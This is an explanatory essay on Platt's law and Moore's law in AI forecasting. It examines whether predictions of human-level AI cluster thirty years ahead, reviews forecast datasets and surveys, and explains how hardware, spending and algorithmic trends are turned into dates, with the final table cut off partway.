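# Platt's law and Moore's law in AI forecasting: the thirty-year prediction, and how far AI progress comes from hardware or from algorithms

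## What is Platt's law, and where does it come from?

Platt's law is a half-serious rule that anyone who forecasts human-level AI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will predict that it is about thirty years away. A forecaster in 1990 would predict 2020, and one in 2020 would predict 2050. The law is named after Charles Platt, a writer, journalist and computer programmer who was born in London in 1945 and moved to the United States in 1970. He wrote science fiction, including the novel *The Silicon Man* (1991), and became a senior writer for *Wired*.

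The usual wording of Platt's law is much newer than the idea. It comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s. In it, a character with his name argues with forecasters from 1988 onwards. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and the older term "strong AI" both roughly mean human-level AI.) Yudkowsky describes "a law generalized by Charles Platt", under which a forecast "will put strong AI thirty years out from when the forecast is made".

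His target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation. Cotra had derived a date from biological anchors, quantities such as the computing power of the brain. Before the foundation's side has explained its method, Yudkowsky's character asks whether the report by any chance puts AGI about thirty years away. The median estimate turns out to be 2050. (The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), who reviewed the dispute, gives the median as 2052, so thirty-two years.)

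### Moore's law on the other side

Alexander titled one part of his review "What Moore's Law Giveth, Platt's Law Taketh Away". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People who forecast AI from it reason that, because computers gain power at a steady pace, they can calculate the year by which a machine will have the computing power of a brain. Platt's law is the reply that forecasters have been calculating that year for decades and it remains as far away as ever.

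Both laws can be true. Chips can improve on schedule while forecasters keep moving the predicted date of human-level AI later, if they also keep raising their estimate of what it requires.

Strictly, Moore's law is only about transistors. Forecasters usually care more about hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Alexander estimates that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOPs in 2020. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, though she conceded that halving had recently taken closer to three or four years.

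Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It can grow even if chips don't improve, because developers can pay for more of them. Alexander attributed most of the growth he saw up to 2022 to this spending. So a graph of training compute is not a graph of Moore's law, although people often read it as one.

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that a system can reach the same performance with less computation. Cotra assumed it would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

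For example, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $10 million at the 2020 price. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost $625,000 ten years later, after four halvings. If better methods also halve the computation needed every two and a half years, the run will then need only a sixteenth of the operations, about 6 × 10²², and cost about $39,000. Together, hardware and algorithms each cut the cost by a factor of 16, for a total of 256.

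Anyone can check the hardware half of that sum against price lists. The algorithmic half is much closer to a guess, so a forecaster who predicts the hardware exactly can still be badly wrong about the date. Forecasters who estimate the algorithmic half also assume that researchers ten years on will be doing the same kind of thing with less computation, which is one of the points Yudkowsky disputes.

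### A remark in a parenthesis

Yudkowsky traces the law to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that machines more intelligent than people would soon take over technological progress, after which the old ways of thinking about the future would stop working. He wrote the paper for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Its abstract opens by forecasting that people will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

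In the body of the paper, Vinge repeats that he expects greater-than-human intelligence during the next thirty years. He then adds in parentheses that Platt has pointed out that AI enthusiasts "have been making claims like this for the last thirty years".

That claim differs from Yudkowsky's. In Vinge's sentence, thirty years is how long enthusiasts had been making such predictions, going back to the early 1960s, not how far ahead they placed the event. If researchers had spent those three decades promising AI within ten years, Platt's remark as Vinge reports it would be true, but the thirty-year law would be false.

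Still, Yudkowsky's version has some basis in what Vinge wrote. "Claims like this" refers back to a claim with a thirty-year window, and if "like this" covers the window too, then Platt's complaint was that people had been saying "in the next thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge seems to have taken it that way. He next says that he wants to avoid a "relative-time ambiguity", and he commits himself to calendar years by saying he will be surprised if the event comes before 2005 or after 2030. That precaution makes most sense if the problem with the earlier claims was that their window kept moving forward. Even so, "within thirty years" sets an outer limit, whereas Yudkowsky's law has forecasters naming a point. His law also applies to *any* AI forecast, and Vinge's sentence doesn't go that far.

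Vinge cites no publication for the remark, only a "Private Communication". He kept the remark but dropped the reference in a slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he also published in *Whole Earth Review*. A later reprint with notes he added in 2003, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), includes the words "private communication" in the text itself. Yudkowsky dates Platt's generalization to the 1980s, but the written source he gives for it is Vinge's 1993 paper.

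In his own article, *Superhumanism*, Platt profiled the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to become as smart as people by 2040. Elon University's record of the prediction dates the article to 1995, so the horizon was forty-five years. The forecast was Moravec's, and Platt's reporting it doesn't mean he endorsed it. The only other evidence for the law's origin is Yudkowsky's report of a private remark by Platt. It seems fair to credit Platt with noticing that the promises were never fulfilled, and safer to credit Yudkowsky with the wording that the forecast is always thirty years.

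### Vinge's own forecast

Vinge knew of Platt's remark when he wrote, so his headline figure is odd evidence for the law. Yudkowsky conjectures that Vinge chose "within thirty years" as a joke at his own expense, because an audience that had heard strong AI promised in thirty years would now hear superintelligence promised in thirty years. Yudkowsky admits that one would have to ask Vinge, and he treats the range of 2005 to 2030, twelve to thirty-seven years after the paper, as the real prediction. The abstract's thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, but the range has a few years left.

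The forecast rested largely on the hardware trend, which Vinge took from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He noted that even people who accepted this approach were unsure how computers compared with the brain. At a workshop on building thinking machines in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

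Vinge also did not think that hardware would be enough. He expected many false starts with the software, so that self-aware machines would come only after computers had grown substantially more powerful than brains. In his 2003 notes he stood by his range, but he now thought the strongest argument against his forecast was that people might build the hardware and never manage to organize it. For that case he proposed a "semi-whimsical" rule, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount, and a millionfold gain would add six times that amount. Vinge does not connect this rule with Platt.

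### Three claims under one name

People can mean at least three things by Platt's law, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. The forecast horizon can be written as D − F, where F is the year someone makes a forecast and D is the year they name.

Taken literally, the law is that D − F clusters around thirty, which one can check by collecting forecasts and subtracting. Scott Alexander points out that some famous forecasts don't fit. In 1988 Moravec gave a date of 2010, and in 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave 2023, so both were looking twenty-two years ahead. In a rival version of the folklore, AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested that version in *How We're Predicting AI* and found evidence for it.

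The law can also mean that the date recedes, so that D becomes about a year later for every year that passes. On this reading, the horizon can be any length as long as it stays constant. Moravec and Kurzweil fit this perfectly, since they wrote thirteen years apart and named dates thirteen years apart. However, two forecasters prove very little, and these two worked from different estimates of the brain. An average horizon near thirty years cannot show that the date recedes. Suppose that forecasters in 2010, 2020 and 2030 all name 2050. Their horizons are forty, thirty and twenty years, which average thirty, but the date has not moved.

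In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy uses this distinction to defend itself. It argues that the same method, run in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050, so the thirty-year gap in 2020 is a coincidence of when Cotra wrote. If that is right, it answers the charge that the predicted date keeps moving later. Yudkowsky still objects, because his main complaint is of the third kind, about where the number comes from.

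Yudkowsky calls the figure of thirty years "psychologically overdetermined" and says it ends up sounding reasonable to would-be forecasters. It probably appeals to them because thirty years is near enough to be interesting but far enough off that nobody will soon hold them to it. If forecasters choose the number for this reason, it carries no information about AI. Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end, somebody will still be publishing a biologically inspired estimate of thirty years, and that it will be exactly as informative as the one from 2020.

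A cluster of forecasts around thirty years does not by itself show a psychological error, because sound reasoning can produce the same pattern. Suppose someone believes that AI depends on a single unpredictable insight, which has about a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year. They should put the median date thirty years away, and if the insight has not come ten years later, they should say thirty years again. This reasoning is not available to people who forecast from Moore's law. They believe that each year of cheaper computation brings AI closer, so if their predicted date stays thirty years away, they have been raising their estimate of the computation required and should explain why.

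Agreement among forecasters is ambiguous in the same way. Cotra's date was close to the one on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and within about ten years of the median in a survey of AI researchers. Alexander at first counted this in her favour, reasoning that different methods converge on the truth, as hundreds of different proofs all reach Pythagoras's theorem. Platt's law made him wonder whether everyone was adjusting their numbers until the result sounded sensible.

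Alexander uses a parody to show how easily that could happen. A Victorian scientist observes that the Moon travels through space and concludes that a ship as large as the Moon could do so too. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long, and the scientist takes the Moon to be 350,000 metres across (too small by a factor of ten, which is part of the joke), so ships must double in length 10.8 times to match it. If they double every eighteen years, space travel arrives in 2052. Alexander rounded that doubling time up from fifteen years, which would have given a date of about 2020, so a small choice that looks defensible moved the prediction by three decades.

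So to support the suspicion that a forecaster steered towards thirty years, a critic would have to find inputs in the forecast that the forecaster could have set differently and that would have changed the answer. Cotra's model supports the suspicion less than the parody might suggest. When Alexander replaced several of her inputs with ones he preferred, the median moved from 2052 to about 2065.

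## Do AI forecasts really cluster thirty years ahead?

The literal reading of Platt's law is the easiest to test. For *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala calculated how many years ahead dozens of old forecasts had placed human-level AI. The forecasts came from a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the database for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

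The forecasts came in different formats, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone gave even odds for a particular year, he took that year. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

The forecast dates varied widely, and the clearest cluster was around twenty years ahead, not thirty. Gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common, and seven forecasts were for dates after 2100. Only 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) fell in the cluster, which ran from 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that experts prefer that range. The fifteen forecasts that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same cluster.

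### Twenty years or thirty?

AI Impacts, a research group, later cleaned up the same data. Its staff removed duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, and survey results that Armstrong and Sotala had counted as single predictions. They kept only one prediction when someone had made several within ten years. They also added a few predictions they knew of, bringing the total to 65. The median horizon in the resulting *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is thirty years, the same as in Platt's law.

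Part of the difference comes from how each team converted predictions into dates. AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. Under that rule, "within thirty years" counts as thirty years, but under Armstrong's midpoint rule it could count as fifteen. On the same 65 predictions, Armstrong's method gives a median date of 2030 and AI Impacts' method gives 2037.

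Neither method is obviously better. AI Impacts points out that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and people who expect it "within about 100 years" probably don't have the fifty-year disagreement that Armstrong's rule might suggest. But someone who agrees that there will be AI by 2060 may expect it by 2020, and AI Impacts would still record 2060. Its thirty-year figure is therefore an upper bound on what the forecasters believed.

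Even a famous forecast can be hard to assign a single date. Readers who commented on Yudkowsky's dialogue disputed the 2010 date it gives for Moravec's forecast. They noted that Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach humanlike computing power before 2010, but a $1,000 personal computer to do so only by 2030. One of them cited a passage in *Mind Children* about human equivalence in forty years, which would mean 2028. If that is the right date, Moravec's forecast had a forty-year horizon and no longer pairs neatly with Kurzweil's.

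### Who made the forecasts?

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, this finding came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column they took for a list of experts recorded how each person had reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Kurzweil and Moravec were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert, because they had relied on their own authority for some predictions and not for others.

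Armstrong then redid the chart with people sorted by field. Among AGI researchers, 54% of forecasts were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The bump seems to come mostly from AGI researchers and futurists, though AI Impacts warns that the data are very sparse.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three small groups. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a tight-knit set of futurists who mostly met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky was one of the futurists, and MIRI, which he had co-founded, commissioned the collection of predictions.

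Kruel's interviewees were more varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But Kruel asked them all more or less the same questions at about the same time, so the interviews could be treated as one small survey that makes up a third of the data. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other social networks, for example in machine learning, would have found a fairly different set of forecasts, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in this set.

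His review found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's dating of Platt's generalization to the 1980s, when hardly anyone was publishing forecasts to generalize from. Platt may have been thinking of forecasts from the 1960s, or of unpublished predictions that people had told him.

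Most forecasts from before 1971 were too short to fit the thirty-year pattern. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, sixteen years ahead, and in 1970 he gave it as 1994, twenty-four years ahead, plus or minus ten years. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that this was a forecast of human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in many kinds of work. *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

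All six forecasts from before 1980 in AI Impacts' version of the data have horizons below thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time (one half to the sixth power). Early enthusiasts seem to have been more optimistic than later ones. The complaint that they had been promising AI for decades is fair, but they were promising it in less than thirty years.

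They also didn't speak for the field. Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, in the only such survey before 2005 that Muehlhauser knows of. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that one expert expected adult human-level AI in ten years, 16 in twenty years, 20 in fifty years, and 26, the largest group, in more than fifty years, which meant after 2022.

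### Has the date kept moving?

The year of a forecast and its horizon would have a strong negative correlation if forecasters all had one fixed date in mind, and no correlation if the date receded by a year every year. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13, which is close to zero. The median predicted date was 2024 in forecasts from before 2000 and 2042 in later ones.

This is weaker evidence for a receding date than it looks, because most of these people made their predictions within twenty years of one another, which left little time for the date to recede. The mix of forecasters also changed. Among AI researchers, the median moved from 1988 before 2000 to 2051 afterwards. Among futurists, it barely changed, from 2031 to 2030. The early medians rest on only seven AI researchers and eight futurists, so a few different people could have changed them. Still, most forecasts based on Moore's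 law probably came from futurists, and if so, Platt's law is least accurate for the people Yudkowsky meant it to describe.

After Yudkowsky's dialogue came out in 2021, people who looked at past forecasts disagreed about whether they supported Platt's law. Matthew Barnett collected forecasts in a comment and judged the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least for a law proposed half in jest. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy disagreed in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought a trend line through the data would not be especially close to Platt's line and would have implied a horizon of more than thirty years for Cotra's report. His own median was forty years, and he knew several people who had read the same report and settled on fifteen years or less.

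Karnofsky would have accepted a softer complaint, that it is suspicious for the report to give the same reasonable-sounding "few decades" people have long given. But he didn't think this weakened the report much either. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, as he expected, or sooner, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, then "a few decades" was a good answer in both 1990 and 2020. This seems to me a good reply to the charge that such forecasts must be wrong, though it doesn't show that anyone had good reasons for them.

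### What surveys and forecasting sites show

Surveys are a better test because everyone answers the same question, including people who would not otherwise announce a dramatic prediction. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines *high-level machine intelligence* as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace repeated the survey with the same wording in 2022 and again in October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

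Other teams used other definitions. Müller and Bostrom also asked experts about high-level machine intelligence in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They had published a short version of their results in 2014. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) was about machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks.

The forecasting site Metaculus weights its users' forecasts by how often they have been right before. It has two popular questions on general AI, which Alexander calls Easy and Hard in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). The Easy system must pass the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The Hard system must answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both must also pass a Turing test, by passing for a person in conversation.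 Both definitions are easier to meet than Grace's. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* uses the most demanding definition and reports figures from a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. It defines AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly.

| Forecast made | Source | What must exist | Even odds by | Horizon in years |
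|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie's poll | Adult human-level intelligence | 1992–2022 (middle respondent) | 20–50 |
| 2014 (published) | Müller and Bostrom | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 | 26–36 |
| 2016 | Grace's survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | 45 |
| 2016 | Grace's survey | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2138 | 122 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
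| 2020 | Metaculus, at launch | Easy question | 2055 | 35 |
| 2020 | Metaculus, after GPT-3 | Easy question | 2033 | 13 |
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2052 | 32 |
| 2022 | Cotra's update | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 2040 | 18 |
| 2022 | Metaculus | Easy and Hard questions | Late 2020s or early 2030s | About 5–10 |
| 2022 | Grace's survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 | 38 |
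| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | AI that fully replaces human labour | After 2070 (13% by then) | Over 48 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 24 |

Only a few of these horizons are near thirty years. The two figures from Grace's 2016 survey are the most troubling, because she regarded them as answers to the same question worded differently. A machine that beats people at every task can presumably also do every job, yet respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every job seventy-seven years after they could beat people at every task.

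The dates did not keep receding either. In Grace's survey, the date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, so the horizon shrank by about six years. The date then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. Cotra's date moved twelve years earlier between 2020 and 2022. On Metaculus's Easy question, users cut about twenty years from the date after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, added back about fifteen, and then cut it again in April 2022, when Google published a paper on a larger model called PaLM.

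The clearest case of a receding date comes from people the 2019 survey recontacted. Their aggregate forecast slipped fourteen years, from 2062 to 2076, in only three years. The most recent of these forecasts were made in 2023, and forecasts that moved thirteen years in one year may well have moved again since.

### Why would people settle on a few decades?

If forecasters choose a number of years because it sounds reasonable, they should give the same number whenever they are asked. Alexander tested this with Grace's 2016 and 2022 surveys, which also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Under Platt's law, every predicted date would have moved six years later between the surveys, whereas no date would have moved if respondents had stuck to calendar years. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

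The 2022 group's errors also support Alexander's suspicion. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, but in 2022 the median respondent expected a program that good in 2027. Three months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Alexander's judges thought met five more of the milestones. The experts had expected those to take four to ten years. In both surveys, respondents seem to have put tasks that sounded moderately hard five to ten years away and tasks that sounded hard about fifty years away, without much regard for what AI could already do.

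This might be a reasonable way to answer a question one has never thought about. Armstrong and Sotala note in *How We're Predicting AI* that experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who forecasts human-level AI may have to wait a whole career. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, also guessed that most forecasts were close to gut reactions, because she had looked for the reasoning behind them and found little. However, none of this explains why people would choose thirty years in particular, and the people in her 2016 survey found 45 or 122 years reasonable.

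Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed a rival explanation in 2007, which he called the Maes-Garreau law. He argued that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive at the last moment they could still be alive to enjoy it. Kelly took the idea partly from Pattie Maes of MIT, who had collected all the public predictions she could find that people would copy their minds into computers. She found that the predicted dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data.

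The Maes-Garreau law fits predictions of human-level AI poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If people expected AI at the end of their own lives, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a seventy-year-old about ten, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation as −0.017, which is close to zero. Maes may have been right about mind uploading, which could save a person from death, and people may have less reason to hope that human-level AI will arrive before they die.

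Selection of optimists is more plausible. People who think AI will succeed soon are more likely to make a career of it, and those who think *general* AI will succeed soon are more likely to work on that. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds that the median AGI researcher expects human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. Some of that gap may exist because AGI researchers know more about the question. But if much of it comes from selection, the published record would be too optimistic, because AGI researchers make a large share of the predictions.

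Predictions that AI will come soon are also more likely to be published, because someone who expects it in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 150. People who compile predictions can add to this bias. Kurzweil once bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original database included this as a prediction by Kurzweil but had no entry for Kapor, who bet against it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares public statements with surveys of similar people and estimates that these biases together shorten predictions by less than a decade.

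Selection of this kind can produce Platt's law without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that people's dates for human-level AI are spread evenly over the next few centuries, that nobody ever changes their date, and that people only publish if they expect AI within sixty years. Published forecasts will then be spread evenly from zero to sixty years ahead, with a median of thirty, whether they are made in 1960, 1990 or 2020. The median predicted date will therefore move one year later each year.

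Forecasts in statements and surveys differ by less than a decade, which suggests that this filter is too weak to be the full explanation. Measuring how much it explains would require following the same people for decades, and little such evidence exists. Good moved his date, and so did the people whom the 2019 survey recontacted. Kurzweil says he has consistently predicted 2029.

### When thirty years is the right answer every time

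A short calculation shows why a constant yearly chance of about 2.3% always gives a median of thirty years. If human-level AI has the same chance *p* of arriving in each year, whatever happened in the years before, the chance that it has still not arrived after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The median wait is the *n* at which this equals one half:

*n* = ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 2.3%, this gives thirty years. Suppose *s* years pass and nothing happens. The chance of waiting at least *n* more years is (1 − *p*)ˢ⁺ⁿ divided by (1 − *p*)ˢ, which is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the median wait is still thirty years, however long we have already waited.

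Someone who believed this in 1956, when the Dartmouth conference brought the first AI researchers together, would have predicted 1986. In 1986 they would have predicted 2016, and in 2020 they would have predicted 2050. They would look foolish, but they might have been right about the odds. With a yearly chance of 2.3%, there is a 23% chance that nothing happens in the sixty-four years from 1956 to 2020, so a wait that long would be only mildly surprising.

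Armstrong and Sotala compare predicting an insight to guessing when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem unsolved since the nineteenth century. Mathematicians seldom guess the date, because a year of failed attempts doesn't reliably bring the proof a year closer.

Nobody knows *p*, which is the weak point of assuming a constant chance. Years without success are some evidence that the problem is harder than expected, so the estimate of *p* should fall. The simplest way to allow for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that success comes in the next year. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that at least *m* more years pass without success. This equals one half when *m* = *n* +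 1, so the median remaining wait is about as long as the wait so far.

If the clock starts in 1956, the rule gives these dates:

| Year of forecast | Years waited | Constant chance of 2.3% | As long again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 2000 | 1985 |
| 1985 | 29 | 2015 | 2015 |
| 1993 | 37 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 2020 | 64 | 2050 | 2085 |

If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, the forecast date moves one year later each year. Under Laplace's rule it moves two years later each year, so the horizon keeps growing and is thirty years only in 1985. Good's forecasts fit Laplace's rule, since he moved his date sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970, but two forecasts are too few to establish a pattern. Across AI Impacts' data the horizon hardly grew, which is closer to a constant chance.

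Laplace's rule is also a fairly low standard for a forecaster to beat, because it considers only how long people have tried without success. Vasco Grilo compared it with Metaculus on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Alexander reports that Metaculus did much better than the rule, but that its lead was smaller on the AI questions. Metaculus users evidently know something about AI beyond how long people have been trying, at least over the short periods that Grilo could score.

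Survey respondents also gave dates for other probabilities, so we can check whether they assumed a constant chance each year. If they did, the wait until a 10% chance should be about 15% of the median wait, and the wait until a 90% chance should be 3.3 times the median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That is four years out of 24, or 17%, and the 2022 figures give 18%, both close to the expected 15%. But these figures combine the answers of people who disagree, and averaging a wide spread of opinions can produce such a curve even if no individual believes in a constant chance.

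Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave AI even odds of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Counting from 2014, the wait for a 90% chance is about twice the wait for even odds. If the yearly chance were constant, the 90% date would be no earlier than 2100, so they expected the yearly chance to rise over time. That makes sense for anyone who thinks research and cheaper computers are gradually bringing AI closer.

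The change from 2022 to 2023 is even harder to reconcile with a constant yearly chance. Grace's respondents moved the date from 2060 to 2047, while someone who believed the chance was constant would have moved it to 2061.

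## How does Moore's law become a date for human-level AI?

To get from Moore's law to a date, forecasters estimate how much computation human-level AI requires and how much is available, and divide the gap by the rate at which it shrinks. Since computing power grows by doubling, it is easiest to count the gap in doublings:

*date* = *start* + log₂(*required* / *available*) / (*h* + *s* + *a*)

The logarithm is the number of times the available computation must double, so a thousandfold gap is about ten doublings and a millionfold gap is about twenty. The sum in the last brackets is the number of doublings per year, where *h* comes from cheaper hardware, *s* from larger budgets and *a* from better algorithms. For example, if the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, *h* is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

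The three rates can be added because their effects multiply. If a developer spends twice as much, each dollar buys twice as much computation, and better methods get twice as much out of each operation, the total gain is eightfold, or three doublings. Forecasters use the term *effective compute* for physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. Better algorithms actually lower the computation required rather than raise the amount available, but either way, doubling their efficiency narrows the gap between the two by one doubling.

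The formula assumes growth rates stay constant, or that the forecaster can average over changes in them. It also leaves out everything AI needs besides computation, so anyone who relies on it is betting that researchers will know how to use the computation soon after they get it.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations per second, based on the retina, the best-understood part of the brain at the time. As Yudkowsky recounts it, Moravec then extended a graph of computer speeds and found that supercomputers would reach this figure in about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

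For a given estimate of the brain's computing power, Moravec's date depended on the price of the computer. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Those prices differ by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, over twenty years, so he was assuming that computing power per dollar would double about every eighteen months. At that pace, if his estimate of the brain was too low by a factor of a hundred, the date would slip by only ten years. (Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec, who assumes faster growth, thinks it would slip by about seven.) The method is attractive because a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still expect to get the decade roughly right.

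In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, two thousand times Moravec's figure, and he expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. At Moravec's rate of hardware improvement, a $1,000 computer would not reach that speed until about 2046. Kurzweil still predicted an earlier year than Moravec for a personal computer to match the brain, because he expected hardware to improve much faster.

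He also expected the improvement to accelerate. He thought that by 2049, $1,000 would buy ten billion times the power of a brain, which implies a doubling about every nine months after 2023. Over the next ten years, the price of that machine would fall from $1,000 to one cent, halving every seven months.

At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why Moore's law would stay on the same track once AIs could spend thousands of subjective years on chip research. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil answered that the AIs' faster research would be what kept the trend going. Yudkowsky found this bizarre, because human thinking produces Moore's law and he saw no reason for the trend to stay the same once much faster minds took over the work. His objection matters for the date of human-level AI if machines start to speed up research before they reach that level.

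*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures, gives a short history of these forecasts. Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted around 2000 that AGI would come in the late 2020s, so Kurzweil seems to have allowed a few years between the $1,000 machine and the AI. By 1999, Moravec had moved his date from 2010 to 2040. He had pushed it back thirty years over an eleven-year period, while Platt's law implies a delay of only eleven years.

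### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the operations per second needed to *run* a mind. Modern neural networks need far more computation to train than to run. Training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years. Cotra therefore estimated the total number of operations in a training run.

Cotra started from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Moravec's figure is at the bottom of that range and Kurzweil's is near the top. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which passes on a signal about once a second, so if each signal counts as one operation, a rough middle value is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra assumed that machines would use computation somewhat less efficiently, and settled on 10¹⁶. If it performed ten operations per second for each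 parameter (an adjustable number inside a neural network), such an AI would have 10¹⁵ parameters, about ten thousand times as many as GPT-3.

Cotra used trends from past machine-learning projects to estimate, from the network's size, how much compute it would take to train. The estimate depends on how long the system must wait to find out whether it acted well. A gambler at a slot machine waits a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. She considered short, medium and long waits, and each step up multiplied the training compute by a thousand.

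She also tried three other anchors. The first is the computation a person's brain does while growing up, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ operations. The second is the computation done over evolution, with 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment for about 10¹⁶ seconds, each doing 10⁵ operations per second, for a total of 10⁴¹. This treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because larger animals hardly affect the total. The third treats the human genome as a set of 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters that take very long to train.

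In round numbers, her anchors were:

| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cost in 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | $10 million | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short wait | 10³⁰ | $10 trillion | 20% |
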